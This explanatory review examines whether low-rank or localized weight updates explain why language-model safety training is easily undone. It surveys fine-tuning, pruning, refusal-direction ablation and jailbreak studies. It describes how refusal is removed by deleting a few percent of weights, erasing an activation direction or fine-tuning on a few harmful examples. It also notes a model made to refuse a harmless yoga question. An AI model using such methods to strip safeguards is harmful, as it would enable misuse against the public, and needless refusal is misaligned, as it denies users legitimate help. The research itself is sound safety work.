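# Low-rank and localized safety updates in language models as a cause or a symptom of shallow safety

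## Safety training, weight updates and the question about rank

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It mostly works, and a commercial chat model will usually decline a plain request for help with a fraud. But it is easy to undo. A little further training, sometimes on harmless data, can make the same model comply while it still answers other questions about as well as before. Researchers who looked inside such models noticed that refusal often seems to depend on a small part of the model, or on a change that acts in only a few directions. Researchers disagree about whether safety is easy to undo because it occupies so little of the model, and stating that question precisely requires some linear algebra.

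### What training changes in a model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules. The attention module uses several parallel units, called attention heads, to carry information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can take up information about the noun it stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) module then works on each position separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic on how these models work, describes both modules as reading from and writing to one running vector per position, called the residual stream. The modules read and write by matrix multiplication.

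The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed until someone trains or edits the model. Activations are the vectors that the model computes while producing an answer, and they differ with every prompt.

The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its downloadable models, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer has four weight matrices in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP, so a stage of training could alter 224 matrices across the layers. Each query matrix measures 4,096 by 4,096.

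Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting model can continue a document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training teaches it to do both. The two most common forms of post-training are instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. Its simplest form is instruction tuning on harmful questions paired with refusals.

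### How researchers measure refusal, and how easily it goes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Studies differ over what counts as a harmful answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave a model 100 harmful instructions and counted a success whenever the reply lacked typical refusal phrases. This test is easy to run, but it also counts gibberish as a success. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. A third scale, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and scores how specific and convincing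 an answer is as well as whether the model complied, so a 0.9 on it does not mean the same thing as a 90% success rate by phrase matching.

Qi and colleagues found that, by their stricter measure, one pass of training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, even though the data was not designed as an attack. Training on ten harmful examples instead raised the rates to 50.0% for Llama and 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make the models safe. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes".

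The same pattern appears in newer models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) against nine kinds of tampering. When they tuned one form of retraining solely to maximize the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Harmful answers from a model that has lost so much ability may be of little use to anyone, so they counted only tampering that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value. Within that limit, the worst case for every model still scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. Some of the 21 were base models that had never been through post-training, so their scores are weak evidence of how tampering removes safety training, but the set also included ordinary chat models and five variants with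 built-in defences against tampering. Training on harmless data again raised harmfulness, but by less.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, describes the safeguards on open-weight models as "relatively easy to remove". The robustness of such safeguards is still hard to evaluate reliably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A literature summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls safety behaviour from fine-tuning "shallow and cheaply reversible".

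Shallow safety is safe behaviour that a small later change to the weights, activations or prompt can undo while the model's capabilities remain. This definition refers only to behaviour and leaves open where in the model safety is located and how many directions it takes up. Otherwise, the claim that concentrated safety is shallow would be true by definition and could not be tested experimentally.

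### Rank and stable rank

Take one weight matrix after a stage of training and subtract the same matrix as it stood before. The difference is the weight update:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

A model has one ΔW for each of its matrices. To see what an update does, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

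Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, σ₁ is the largest strength. When an activation x reaches the matrix, the first piece measures how far x points along v₁, multiplies that by σ₁, and adds that much of u₁ to the output. If v₁ lined up with whatever in the activations marks a request as harmful, and u₁ with whatever triggers a refusal, that piece alone could produce much of the effect of safety training in that layer.

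The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, or equivalently the number of independent directions in which the matrix acts. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4,096. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note at the start of their analysis in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change a matrix's rank. Ordinary training slightly changes every entry of a matrix over many noisy steps, so we should expect almost any update to have nearly full rank, even when a few directions account for nearly all of its size. We would then learn very little from counting non-zero singular values.

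Stable rank is the common repair. It divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

An update with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but its stable rank is only (100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.03, because one singular value is much larger than the others. An update with singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5 also has rank 4, and its stable rank is (25 + 25 + 25 + 25)/25 = 4. The stable rank of a non-zero matrix always lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. The gap can be very large. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix whose singular values halve each time (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), which has full rank at any size but a stable rank that never exceeds 4/3.

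Stable rank can be misleading. It ignores an update's overall size, so making an update a hundred times weaker doesn't change its stable rank, even if the original transforms the model and the weaker version has no visible effect. It also weights directions only by their singular values, but a direction with a small singular value can still affect the model's answers if the activations are large along it.

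Stable rank also does not add up sensibly over successive stages of training. The rank of a sum of two matrices is never more than the sum of their ranks, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that this does not hold for stable rank. Suppose later training acts only on the strongest direction of the update above and cuts that singular value from 10 to 1. The earlier update had a stable rank of 1.03 and the later one has a stable rank of 1, but the total change now has singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1, which give a stable rank of 4. A partial reversal of safety training could therefore make the overall change look more spread out than before.

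### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and full fine-tuning may change every weight. The main alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and learns a separate, low-rank matrix that it adds on top:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r, which the developer chooses in advance. The constant α scales this update. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. Training adjusts only A and B. Afterwards, the developer can add the product to W permanently or keep it separate as a small removable file called an adapter.

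Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 1 adjusts only 8,192, with 4,096 in B and 4,096 in A. That is one for every 2,048 adjusted in full fine-tuning.

The developer limits the rank of a LoRA update before training begins, so the low rank is not itself evidence about the behaviour the update taught. But the success of training under that limit can be informative. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank", and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. They tested this on ordinary language tasks unrelated to safety.

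### Two readings of the same facts

Researchers largely agree that safety is often shallow and that refusal can depend on a small part of a model, but they disagree about how the two are connected. Wei and colleagues estimate that the critical part is about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks.

On the causal reading, safety is fragile because safety training concentrates its effect in a few directions or places in the weights. Disturbing those is then enough for a later change to break refusal, while the model otherwise works as before.

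If low rank is a symptom of shallow safety, the update is low-rank because refusal, as developers now train it, is simple to specify and so needs few directions. On this view, the low rank results from that simplicity and does not itself make safety fragile.

Wei and colleagues gave an early, cautious version of the causal reading when they wrote that the sparsity of the critical regions "may help explain" why fine-tuning compromises safety so easily. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue much more boldly that alignment sits in a low-dimensional set of directions where small movements do great damage, and that this makes it brittle by nature. The symptom reading starts from *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, in which Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) taught models to refuse with rank-1 adapters and suggested that the safety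 task is "inherently low-rank". They wanted to keep a model's reasoning ability intact during safety training and did not set out to explain fragility, so the symptom reading goes further than they do.

The right repair depends on which reading is correct. If concentration is the cause, developers should spread the safety update over more directions and more of the model, preferably over parts that ordinary abilities also need, so that nobody can remove the safety without damaging those abilities. Wei and colleagues hope for methods of this kind. If low rank is only a symptom, spreading the same simple refusal more widely leaves it as simple as before, and developers should instead teach the model to do more than decline at the first sign of a harmful request.

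Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that full fine-tuning for safety harms reasoning because it makes unnecessary changes in many directions. If they are right, a developer who wrongly blames low rank for shallow safety and spreads the update across more directions would reduce the model's ability and might not make it safer. A developer could also make the opposite mistake, and make some sacrifice to enrich the safety behaviour only to find that it still depends on the same few directions.

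## Five different measurements called "low-rank" or "localized"

Both readings start from the observation that safety occupies only a small part of a model. Papers support this observation with at least five different measurements. Some measure the rank of the update from training. Others look for the sufficient rank, the smallest update rank with which a model can learn to refuse. Pruning studies search for the smallest part of the model whose removal ends refusal, and interpretability studies count the directions in the activations that carry the refusal signal. More recent papers measure how much of the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities react to small weight changes, lies in a few weight directions.

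A model can score low on one of these measurements and high on another. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers after full safety fine-tuning, although rank-1 adapters produced comparable refusals.

### The rank of the update

Researchers may use an update's singular values to report its rank, its stable rank, or the share of the update in its leading directions. These measures can give very different impressions of the same kind of training.

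Two papers describe the updates from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems differently. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls them nearly full-rank, while *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls them approximately low-rank. Cai and colleagues kept only the largest singular component of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original model. The resulting models kept about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance on average. Yet with DAPO, one of the training algorithms, that component made up only 19.3% of the update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values) before scaling. A matrix with that share has a stable rank of 1/0.193², or about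 27. So an update can have nearly full rank, a stable rank in the tens, and a single direction per matrix that is enough for solving mathematics problems.

The other directions still affect test scores. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept only the top direction in five models. In four of them, scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points. They suggest that the weaker directions are responsible for safety, among other things. This seems too strong, because general knowledge scores on MMLU also fell by about three points in the same four models, and answering questions about safety is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. In the fifth model, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, the SafetyBench score rose by 21 points.

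It is also unclear what counts as low. For a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the stable rank is about a quarter of the maximum rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares this kind of noise with updates in two small models. In the query matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, supervised fine-tuning gave a stable rank of 3.2% of the maximum, against 25% for noise. But training on Wikipedia text or on code gave 3.1%, and training on shuffled words, which have almost no coherent content, gave 1.1%. Fine-tuning seems to produce concentrated updates whatever the data, so a low stable rank after safety training would tell us little about safety without a comparison with other kinds of training. The values that Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe as high are also low by this standard, since random noise in a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix would have a stable rank of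 about 1,280.

A leading direction of the safety update is not necessarily specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the leading directions of the alignment and safety updates in five models. They then trained the models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the mathematical ability, and also more of the harmfulness, than using random directions that retained the same share of the new update. Any change in the leading directions appears to have a large effect on behaviour.

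### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

A matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Sparsity is easy to confuse with low rank, but two simple matrices show the difference.

The 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so only 4,096 of its 16,777,216 entries (0.024%) are non-zero. But it has full rank, because it returns every input unchanged and its outputs therefore span all 4,096 dimensions. A matrix of the same size filled with ones has no zero entries. Its rows are identical, so every output is a multiple of one vector, and its rank is 1.

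Real updates can combine sparsity with high rank too. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly enough to include methods that train on recorded preferences, such as DPO and KTO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. They also computed the average rank of the update matrices in four of the models:

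| Model and training method | Weights unchanged | Mean rank, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Eurus 7B, PRIME | 77.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, KTO | 81.2% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 99.4% |

The changed weights were also spread across layers rather than localized in particular ones. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except the small layer-normalization components, which hardly changed.

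The high ranks are not very surprising. If 20% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, about 800 change in each row, and a matrix with that many scattered non-zero entries almost always has full rank. Rounding also raises the rank. Merging a rank-1 adapter into the stored weights gives each entry its own small rounding error, so the difference between the old and new weights will usually have nearly full rank.

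Rounding may also explain much of the sparsity. Developers usually store model weights in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, gives the resulting rule that a change smaller than 1/512 of a weight always disappears when the result is rounded to the nearest value. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its value changes. A typical step in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003, so this would take about 20 steps in the same direction. These steps accumulate only if the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because otherwise each one is rounded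 away.

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed a different main cause: reinforcement learning trains on answers close to those the model already gives, so it has little to change. They have some evidence for this, since supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7%. They also reported that most weights never changed during one training run.

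But later experiments showed that numerical precision matters a great deal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, a much finer format. The models performed identically, but their updates were not sparse. The updates had full rank for every training algorithm they tried. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient (the signal for which way to move a weight) at each step, although about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both formats in the same training run of a 30-billion-parameter model. In a typical step, more than 99% of the float32 weights changed, but only about 0.6% of their bfloat16 versions did. The figures from these last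 two papers are for single steps, so they can't be compared directly with the share of weights left unchanged by a whole training run.

The two explanations are compatible. Training on familiar answers could keep the steps small, and rounding would then hide them.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of precision from any real tendency for training to change certain weights. They replaced the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues had used to decide whether a weight had changed, because the spacing of bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. With a test that allows for this, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate, which makes each step larger, removed most of the sparsity.

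Zhu and colleagues still argue that precision only amplifies the sparsity, because the training software accumulates updates in float32, so small steps in a consistent direction would eventually show up. They also compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one middle layer, the sets of changed weights had an average overlap of 0.58 (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either), against 0.43 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to favour certain weights. Some of this preference may come from rounding, though. The values that can be stored are closer together for small weights, so small weights change more easily, and Zhu and colleagues found that the visible changes fell on them more often than chance would predict.

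The percentage of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence of how much of a model a behaviour needs. It depends on the number format, the learning rate and when training stops, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity declines as reinforcement learning continues. None of these studies isolates safety training, and supervised fine-tuning on refusals is one of a group of methods that usually produce dense updates.

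### The sufficient rank

Researchers estimate the sufficient rank by training adapters of different ranks on the same data and finding the smallest rank that meets a chosen standard. The result depends on that standard, the data, and which matrices have adapters. The rank applies to each matrix separately, so "rank 1 is enough" does not mean that one direction in the whole model is enough. A model with 32 layers and three MLP matrices per layer has 96 rank-1 updates if every MLP matrix has its own adapter.

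If an update of rank 50 makes a model refuse to the required standard, the sufficient rank should be at most 50, assuming that adapter training can find such an update. But the actual update can have a much higher rank than necessary, because full fine-tuning has no built-in mechanism for finding the smallest adequate change.

Training with a small adapter also doesn't show which direction full fine-tuning used. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters by reinforcement learning and compared them with the top rank-1 component of the full update for the same task. Overall, the two matrices had a similarity close to zero, although their output directions matched somewhat better than their input directions. Many rank-1 updates may produce roughly the same behaviour.

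A behaviour can be complex even when a low-rank update is enough to produce it. Pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about harm, and a rank-1 update may only need to connect that knowledge to a refusal. The change that makes the model refuse is simple, but the computation behind the refusal might still use a large part of the model.

### The smallest part whose removal ends refusal

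In deletion experiments, researchers score weights, neurons, attention heads or directions in the weight matrices by how much each contributes to refusals. They set the highest-scoring ones to zero and check whether the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. Wei and colleagues used this kind of experiment to estimate that about 3% of the weights are critical. Any such figure is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller part whose removal has the same effect.

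Deletion acts on the model's complete weights, including everything the model learned in pretraining, so we may not learn much from it about the update that safety training made. If refusal relies on a harm detector that the model acquired in pretraining, removing that detector could end refusal even if safety training never changed it.

Finding a small critical part also does not show that the whole behaviour is located there. Removing one fuse can darken a house even though the wiring runs through every room. Redundancy can cause the reverse. If a model has twenty separate rank-1 mechanisms that can each produce a refusal, its sufficient rank is 1, but an experimenter would have to disable all twenty to end refusal.

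### The number of activation directions

To find the directions that carry refusal, researchers usually run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then erase this direction from the activations as the model answers and check whether the model still refuses. If it does, they look for further directions. Some earlier studies that Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite found that erasing a single direction could be enough to stop the model from refusing.

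But an activation direction is a property of the signal, and many weights may help produce it. All the modules in a transformer write to the same residual stream, so 32 layers could each add a little along the same direction. The signal would then be one-dimensional even though safety training had changed the whole model.

A low-rank weight update also doesn't imply a low-rank change in activations throughout the model. A rank-1 update in an early layer adds one direction to the activations there, but the nonlinear parts of later layers can turn that into different changes for different prompts, which together may span many directions.

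Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions, with no distinct region for safety. This is compatible with a single refusal direction, because two groups of activations can share nearly all of their directions and still differ, on average, along one of them.

### The concentration of Fisher information

To measure Fisher information for refusal, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, paired 100 safety prompts with refusals. For each pair they computed the gradient g, a list of how much the log-probability of the refusal would change with each weight in a module. They then averaged the product of each gradient with itself:

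F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For a weight direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average of (gᵢ · v)². It is large if a small step along v would greatly change the probability of refusing. The eigenvalues of F give this sensitivity along its main directions, and the largest eigenvalue's share of their sum is the fraction of the sensitivity that lies along a single direction. In a model before safety training, Guo and colleagues found that this share was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for answers to science questions.

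A matrix built from 100 gradients cannot have a rank above 100, so the ranks are informative only when compared between tasks. Even that comparison may partly reflect the training text, since refusals tend to share the same wording, and similar target sentences could produce similar gradients.

The word "direction" can also mislead. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, one direction in F consists of 16,777,216 numbers, one per weight, so it is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can have any rank. If all the Fisher information lay in a single direction, and that direction were proportional to the identity matrix, a step along it would still be a full-rank update. And because F describes the effect of small steps from the current weights, it does not show which way training moved the model to get there.

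### A full-rank update that changes refusal through one direction

An artificial example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a matrix W receives an activation x and writes Wx into the residual stream. Later layers compute a single score, s = r · Wx, where r is a fixed unit vector, and the model refuses if s is above 5.

Now let safety training add one tenth of the identity matrix, so that ΔW = 0.1I. The score changes by

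Δs = r · (0.1x) = 0.1(r · x)

Suppose a harmful prompt has r · x = 20 and an original score of 4. The update raises its score to 6, and the model refuses. A harmless prompt with r · x = 0 keeps its original score.

This update's rank and stable rank are both 4,096, the highest possible, because it is equally strong in every direction. But only the part along r affects refusal. Removing that part would leave an update of rank 4,095, and the model would go back to answering the harmful prompt. The rank-1 update 0.1rrᵀ would have changed the refusal score by the same amount as the full update, so the sufficient rank is 1. The number of activation directions that carry the refusal signal is also 1.

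The concentration of Fisher information depends on the prompts. In this model, the gradient for each prompt is a multiple of the matrix rxᵀ. If all the harmful prompts produce nearly the same activation x, one weight direction holds almost all the Fisher information. If 100 harmful prompts have equal scores and produce orthogonal activations of equal length, the information spreads evenly over 100 directions, with 1% in each, even though refusal still passes through r alone.

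Real safety training does not add a multiple of the identity, and real refusals depend on many nonlinear layers. But the example still shows that spreading an update over more directions does not necessarily make refusal harder to remove, because most of those directions may have nothing to do with refusal.

### What each reading needs

The causal claim has several versions, and each requires different evidence. If the claim is that a low-rank update makes safety fragile, the update made in training must itself be low-rank; showing that a low-rank adapter could have taught the same behaviour is not enough. If the claim is about localization, the relevant measurement is the size of the smallest part whose removal ends refusal. If the claim is that small weight changes do great damage, like the one Springer and colleagues defend, Fisher information must be concentrated.

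The symptom reading relies mainly on a low sufficient rank, which of the five measurements comes closest to measuring how simple the behaviour is to specify. This reading doesn't require every safety update to be low-rank, because full fine-tuning may add changes that refusal does not need.

None of the five quantities directly measures how fragile a model's safety is. Even if a model scored low on all the rank and size measures and its Fisher information were concentrated in one direction, researchers still wouldn't know whether that concentration made its safety easy to undo. To find out, they would have to change one quantity, keep the others as steady as they can, and see whether safety becomes harder to remove.

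| Quantity | How researchers measure it | What the causal reading needs | What the symptom reading needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the actual update | Singular values of ΔW | Low, if the claimed cause is a low-rank update | Low only in the cases where it sets out to explain a low-rank update |
| Sufficient rank | Training adapters of different ranks to the same standard | Nothing | Low |
| Smallest part whose removal ends refusal | Deleting weights, neurons, heads or weight directions | Small, if the claimed cause is localization | Nothing |
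| Number of activation directions | Erasing directions from activations as the model answers | Low only if the claim is about fragility in the activations | Nothing, though a low number would fit |
| Concentration of Fisher information | Eigenvalues of the averaged gradient products | High, if the claim is that small weight changes do great damage | Nothing |

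## How small a part of the model refusal depends on

The view that low-rank and localized safety updates cause shallow safety grew out of deletion experiments on two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues chose them because Meta had released the weights and trained the models extensively for safety. They wanted to find the parts of each model that matter for refusing harmful requests and for little else.

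### Weights and directions specific to safety

Wei and colleagues collected one set of harmful instructions with refusals and another of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For each set, they estimated how much setting a given weight to zero would change the model's predictions of the recorded answers. Many weights scored high on both sets, which is unsurprising, since refusals are also written in ordinary English. The researchers therefore looked for weights that ranked high for refusals but not for everyday answers.

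Deleting less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights, selected in this way, raised the attack success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. When Wei and colleagues also used prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, deleting less than 1% was enough.

They repeated the search using directions instead of single weights. For each matrix, they found the directions that account for most of its output while the model writes a refusal, then excluded any overlap with the leading directions for everyday answers. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix (about 2.5%) had a similar effect. In one case, removing at most six directions per matrix raised attack success on plain harmful requests to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

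The 3% and 2.5% figures seem to be the limits within which Wei and colleagues compared their methods, not estimates of the smallest part of the model that refusal depends on. Three percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is still about 200 million weights.

Three of the six tests offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so a model that guessed would score about 0.375. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 is more than a mild loss, because it removes about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

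The step that takes out what safety shares with everyday answers is essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and removed only the most important direction for refusals from each matrix, accuracy dropped from 0.58 to 0.38, which is about the level of guessing. Their method ranks directions by how much of the matrix's output they carry while the model writes refusals. Most of that output is probably needed for any English sentence, for example to keep the grammar correct and stay on topic, so the top direction for refusals is also a top direction for language in general. A model that has lost it can't write a sensible refusal or answer anything else sensibly.

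Many parts of the model carry the information that a request is harmful, but refusal seems to depend on far fewer of them. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers was less effective at ending refusals than deleting the selected weights.

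These results all come from one family of models released in 2023. *Imprint Reader* (2026) reports a much weaker effect in Qwen3-14B with a different method, which uses gradients to choose whole rows of the weight matrices to delete. Deleting 0.5% of the rows, chosen to make the model refuse less, lowered its refusal rate only from 57.9% to 55.4%. Deleting rows chosen to make it refuse more raised the rate to 64.1%. Refusal may be more spread out in this model, but the search may also have missed the critical weights, and deleting whole rows is imprecise because each row mixes weights with different functions.

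### Freezing the critical weights

If fine-tuning breaks refusal by damaging a small critical part of the model, protecting that part should preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which is enough to weaken its safety, while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

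| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when there were only ten training examples. With 100, it made almost no difference, even though it fixed two thirds of the weights in place, far more than the 3% that the deletion experiments had identified as critical.

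Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the original safety mechanism. Fine-tuning may instead have changed the inputs to that mechanism. A frozen weight still multiplies whatever activations reach it, and the remaining third of the model, about two billion weights, can change those activations. In the artificial example in the previous section, the model refuses when a score s = r · Wx is above 5. Training could end refusal by changing x in an earlier layer, without changing r or W.

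Either way, this result counts against the simplest version of the causal reading, in which fine-tuning removes safety by overwriting the few weights that safety depends on. A weaker version is still possible, in which refusal depends on such a narrow signal that changes almost anywhere in the model can disturb it. But in that case, knowing where the critical weights are would do little to explain how fine-tuning damages safety.

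The test is limited because it covers one model and relies on phrase matching. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights rather than directions, which they had no easy way to freeze. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a study of multilingual models in which freezing safety-related parameters also failed to preserve safety, and another in which freezing a group of layers preserved it.

### One refusal direction, or several

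Refusal may also be localized in a model's activations, not just its weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a single direction in the residual stream that they could use to turn refusal off or on. Erasing it made the models answer many of 100 harmful requests that they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model that was asked for three benefits of yoga replied that such information could be dangerous.

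Erasing the direction left the models' other abilities mostly intact. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on a science test, a mathematics test and MMLU by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics the models refuse to discuss.

The refusal signal is very small but spread across the model. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer and showed that an equivalent change to the weights is a rank-1 edit to each of many matrices throughout the model.

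Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results suggest that "necessary" is too strong for some models. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed had an attack success rate of 62.9% without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and 4.4% with its default one. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern, but the system prompt had little effect on the Qwen models. Some models evidently have other ways of refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists, and acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

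Later work has separated harmfulness from refusal. According to a literature summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at a later position. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. In such cases, the connection between recognizing harm and refusing is easy to break, but the recognition survives.

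Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, questioned whether there is only one direction. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions that turn refusal on and off. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. An n-dimensional cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero,

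where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. If the cone controls refusal, every r in it should work as a refusal direction. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, but larger Qwen models tolerated more dimensions than smaller ones.

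Perpendicular directions may still be part of the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction in the early layers could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers between them are nonlinear. They therefore set a stricter condition: erasing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this condition, though each new one was less effective than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these independent directions at once increased the attack success rate, and erasing four together produced a higher rate than erasing the ordinary refusal direction.

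A search like this may turn up directions that work when an experimenter manipulates them but play no part in normal refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for text that would suppress the first independent direction when added to a harmful request. The text they found defeated the model's refusal 36% of the time. This shows that the input can affect that direction, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary requests.

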